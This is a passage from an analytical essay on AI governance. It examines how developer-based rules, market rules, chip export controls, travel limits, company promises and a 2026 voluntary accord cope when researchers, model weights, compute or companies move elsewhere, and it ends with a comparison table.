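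A company loses less by keeping a model for internal use, because it can still benefit from the model. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, provided they don't affect people's rights. A developer could keep its strongest model for its own researchers and use it to build a weaker one for sale.

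The Commission might answer that a model which does much of the research is essential to the product, but the wording is open to dispute. SB 53 is better on this point because it requires a large developer's plan to cover risks from internal use, and the developer must send the state a summary of its assessments, normally every three months.

### Controls on chips, models and know-how

Customs officers can stop a chip at a border far more easily than a file or an idea. American companies need a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, though President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip there in return for a quarter of the revenue. The controls also apply in other countries, so a developer that moved its data centres to the United Arab Emirates would still need American permission to bring its best chips.

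The chips don't have to move if their users can reach them from elsewhere. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, to train a model on rented servers with Nvidia chips. Each drive held 80 terabytes, so together they carried

4 × 15 × 80 = 4,800 terabytes

A one-gigabit-per-second connection would have taken about 444 days to send that much data. The engineers needed to bring back only the finished weights, which are thousands of times smaller.

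American rules generally don't treat renting out a chip as exporting it. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that a supplier may need a licence if it knows the customer will train models for certain military or weapons uses. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access. If it became law, a Chinese developer could no longer avoid the controls by renting controlled chips in a third country, though officials would depend on cloud companies to identify their customers.

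The United States has also restricted access to particular models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block foreign access to them, which forced it to shut them down (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, describes the controls as "unprecedented" (2026, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*).

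The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. The department lifted them on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic's researchers could not have escaped the restrictions by threatening to resign, because the government had no stake in the company that a walkout could destroy.

How well such an order survives a move depends on its legal form. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by letter, which binds only the company that receives it. If Anthropic's researchers had gone to a rival and trained a similar model, officials would have had to write another letter, whereas a published rule covering all models with certain abilities would have applied to the rival from the start. In January 2025 the government issued a rule closer to this, which would have required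 licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

Export law can apply to staff who stay in the country. Giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. If officials applied this rule to model weights, some foreign researchers would need a licence to work on the weights at any American company.

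China has gone further in restricting people. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. There was no published ban, but those who travelled anyway had to report their plans. According to The Information, some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. Such limits make it harder to join a foreign company but do not stop anyone from moving to another Chinese one.

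The Manus case shows that a government may still prohibit a company's sale after the company has moved abroad. Chinese founders developed Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer, and moved the business from China to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. The Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April, the country's planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

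The company had moved its headquarters to Singapore and had an American buyer, but its founders were still within China's reach. That gave China more power over the deal than it had lost through the move. An order to undo a purchase can return the shares, but it can't make Meta's engineers forget what they had learned in the meantime. Travel limits are also a dangerous remedy for exit threats, because a government that can keep researchers from joining a foreign buyer can just as easily keep them from fleeing a project they think is reckless.

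### Threats to leave a state or a market

A company can threaten a legislature the same way staff threaten a board. The threat is credible if the company would do better elsewhere, and effective if the state would lose more from its departure than from weakening the rule.

OpenAI's dealings with California are the best-known recent case. In September 2025, while the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's executives had discussed leaving California if he opposed it. OpenAI denied having any plans to leave. In October, Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring and announced that OpenAI had promised to stay in the state. Altman wrote that he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to leave if California sued it.

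A threat to leave, if anyone intended one, would have been weak. Most of OpenAI's researchers lived around San Francisco, and Bonta's authority came from charitable assets that OpenAI already held in California. The company also needed a quick settlement, because part of a large investment by the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on finishing the restructuring by the end of the year. Because OpenAI still needed his agreement, Bonta was able to get it to promise to stay in California. The promise keeps the company under his authority but doesn't stop its researchers from moving to another state.

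Altman told reporters in May 2023 that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. The final Act included duties for general-purpose models that the Commission's 2021 proposal did not. A European Parliament draft included some of the lighter treatment OpenAI wanted for these models, but this is poor evidence that the threat worked, because OpenAI had been lobbying for such treatment since 2022.

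California's earlier safety bill, SB 1047, is a more ambiguous case. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that this made no sense, because the bill covered any company doing business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. He mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his stated objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used. Fear of losing companies may have influenced him, along with objections from investors and members of Congress.

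Delaware is much better evidence that a threat to leave can change a law. After a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's Tesla pay package in January 2024, he moved the legal homes of SpaceX and Tesla to Texas. A year later The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was considering the same move. In March 2025 Delaware passed a law that made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling owner and limited which company records they could demand. Supporters presented it as a way to keep companies in the state.

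Changing a company's legal home is different because it takes a shareholder vote and some paperwork, and no staff have to relocate. Delaware gets roughly a quarter of its revenue from companies registered there, so both conditions for a successful threat were easy to meet. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and the same legislature writes the rules for public benefit corporations. Threats to leave may weaken those rules more easily than a safety law that applies to everyone who sells in the state.

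A law may also be weakened without an exit threat. New York's amendment cut the fines and dropped the successor clause to match California more closely, and there is no clear sign that a developer threatened to leave.

### One limit for every rival

If a rule applies to every company that could hire the staff, they gain little by leaving. In the earlier invented example, staying was worth 70 after the board's decision and leaving was worth 85. Suppose a law now imposes the same limit on the host and cuts the value of leaving by a fraction d. Leaving is then worth 85 × (1 − d), and the threat is credible only if

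85 × (1 − d) > 70, or d < 0.18

If the limit also applied at the host and reduced the value of moving there by 30%, leaving would be worth about 60, so staff would stay. The rule doesn't have to be equally strict everywhere, since an 18% reduction at the host would be enough. But staff will choose the best destination available, so one capable company outside the limit, with L still at 85, would restore their threat to leave.

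AI companies have sought permission to set such a limit themselves. In 2026 they asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senators had at one stage secured a narrower exemption in the annual defence policy bill, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

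The companies have reason to worry about American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. A safety motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court would not accept that competition itself was too dangerous. A lawsuit filed in September 2026 already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to a slowdown that harmed paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

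The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect established businesses from newcomers. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson, the FTC chairman, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes ways to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead.

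Others dispute whether the companies need an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes, among its contributors' views, the position that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrow safety cooperation. This is plausible for sharing test results or warning one another about a security flaw, but much less so for an agreement to stop training larger models, which would directly limit what customers can buy.

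The objection that a slowdown agreement would entrench the leading companies depends on whom the agreement binds. If four companies slow down and nobody else has to, newcomers can catch up. But the four companies' staff can then leave for those newcomers, and the agreement won't last long. To prevent this, the four would need some power over outsiders, for instance by persuading chip suppliers not to serve them. A private agreement broad enough to stop exits would therefore also protect the companies already in the lead.

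A statute avoids much of this problem, because it can cover newcomers and lawmakers, rather than the market leaders, decide what it requires. The companies can lobby for a statute together without an antitrust exemption, because the Supreme Court has long protected joint lobbying by competitors. Congress could also let officials supervise an agreement among the companies. In 2020 the government coordinated suppliers of medical equipment during the pandemic under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims. Any antitrust exemption for AI should exclude hiring. Otherwise the companies could agree not to hire one another's researchers, and dissenters would lose their best alternative to staying.

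So far the US government has preferred promises from companies to laws. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies agreed to introduce internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

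The companies have since accepted deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each has until 31 December 2026 to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and to aim for a first review by independent directors. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

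The accord does not legally bind its signatories, so a successor would inherit no legal duty from it. A company founded by former OpenAI staff would not have promised anything. More importantly, the six signatories do not include Microsoft or Amazon, either of which could take in a whole team. A researcher who disliked an auditor's findings could move to either company without breaking the accord or joining a signatory.

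The FTC could give some of these promises legal weight, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. It has been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies since the summer of 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*). If a company falsely claimed to have an independent auditor, the agency might have a case, but only against that company.

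### How each kind of rule copes with a move

The table shows how moving staff, weights, compute or the developer itself affects each rule. "No effect" means the move leaves the rule as strong as before.

| What the rule attaches to | Staff join a rival | A rival licenses the weights | Compute moves to another supplier | The developer moves abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer (SB 53, RAISE Act) | The rival has duties only for large models it trains | The original developer keeps its duties; the licensee often has none | No effect | New York's law still covers models operating there; California's reach is less certain |
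| The market (EU AI Act) | Applies if the rival sells in Europe | Someone owes the duties while the product is on sale there | No effect | No effect, unless the developer gives up European sales |
| Chips (US export controls) | Does not bind staff | Does not cover weights | Restricts shipments, but seldom remote rental | The best chips may need American permission to follow |
| A named model (the June 2026 order) | Staff can build a different model | Depends on whether the order binds the model or only the company | Could restrict servers abroad | Could stop the weights from following |
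| People (China's travel limits) | Staff can join a Chinese rival, but not easily a foreign one | Does not cover weights | No effect | Can keep key staff at home |
| One company's promise (OpenAI's to California) | Does not bind the rival | Does not bind the licensee | No effect | Rules out the move |
| A voluntary accord (September 2026) | Covers the rival only if it signed | Covers the licensee only if it signed | No effect | Nothing enforces it |
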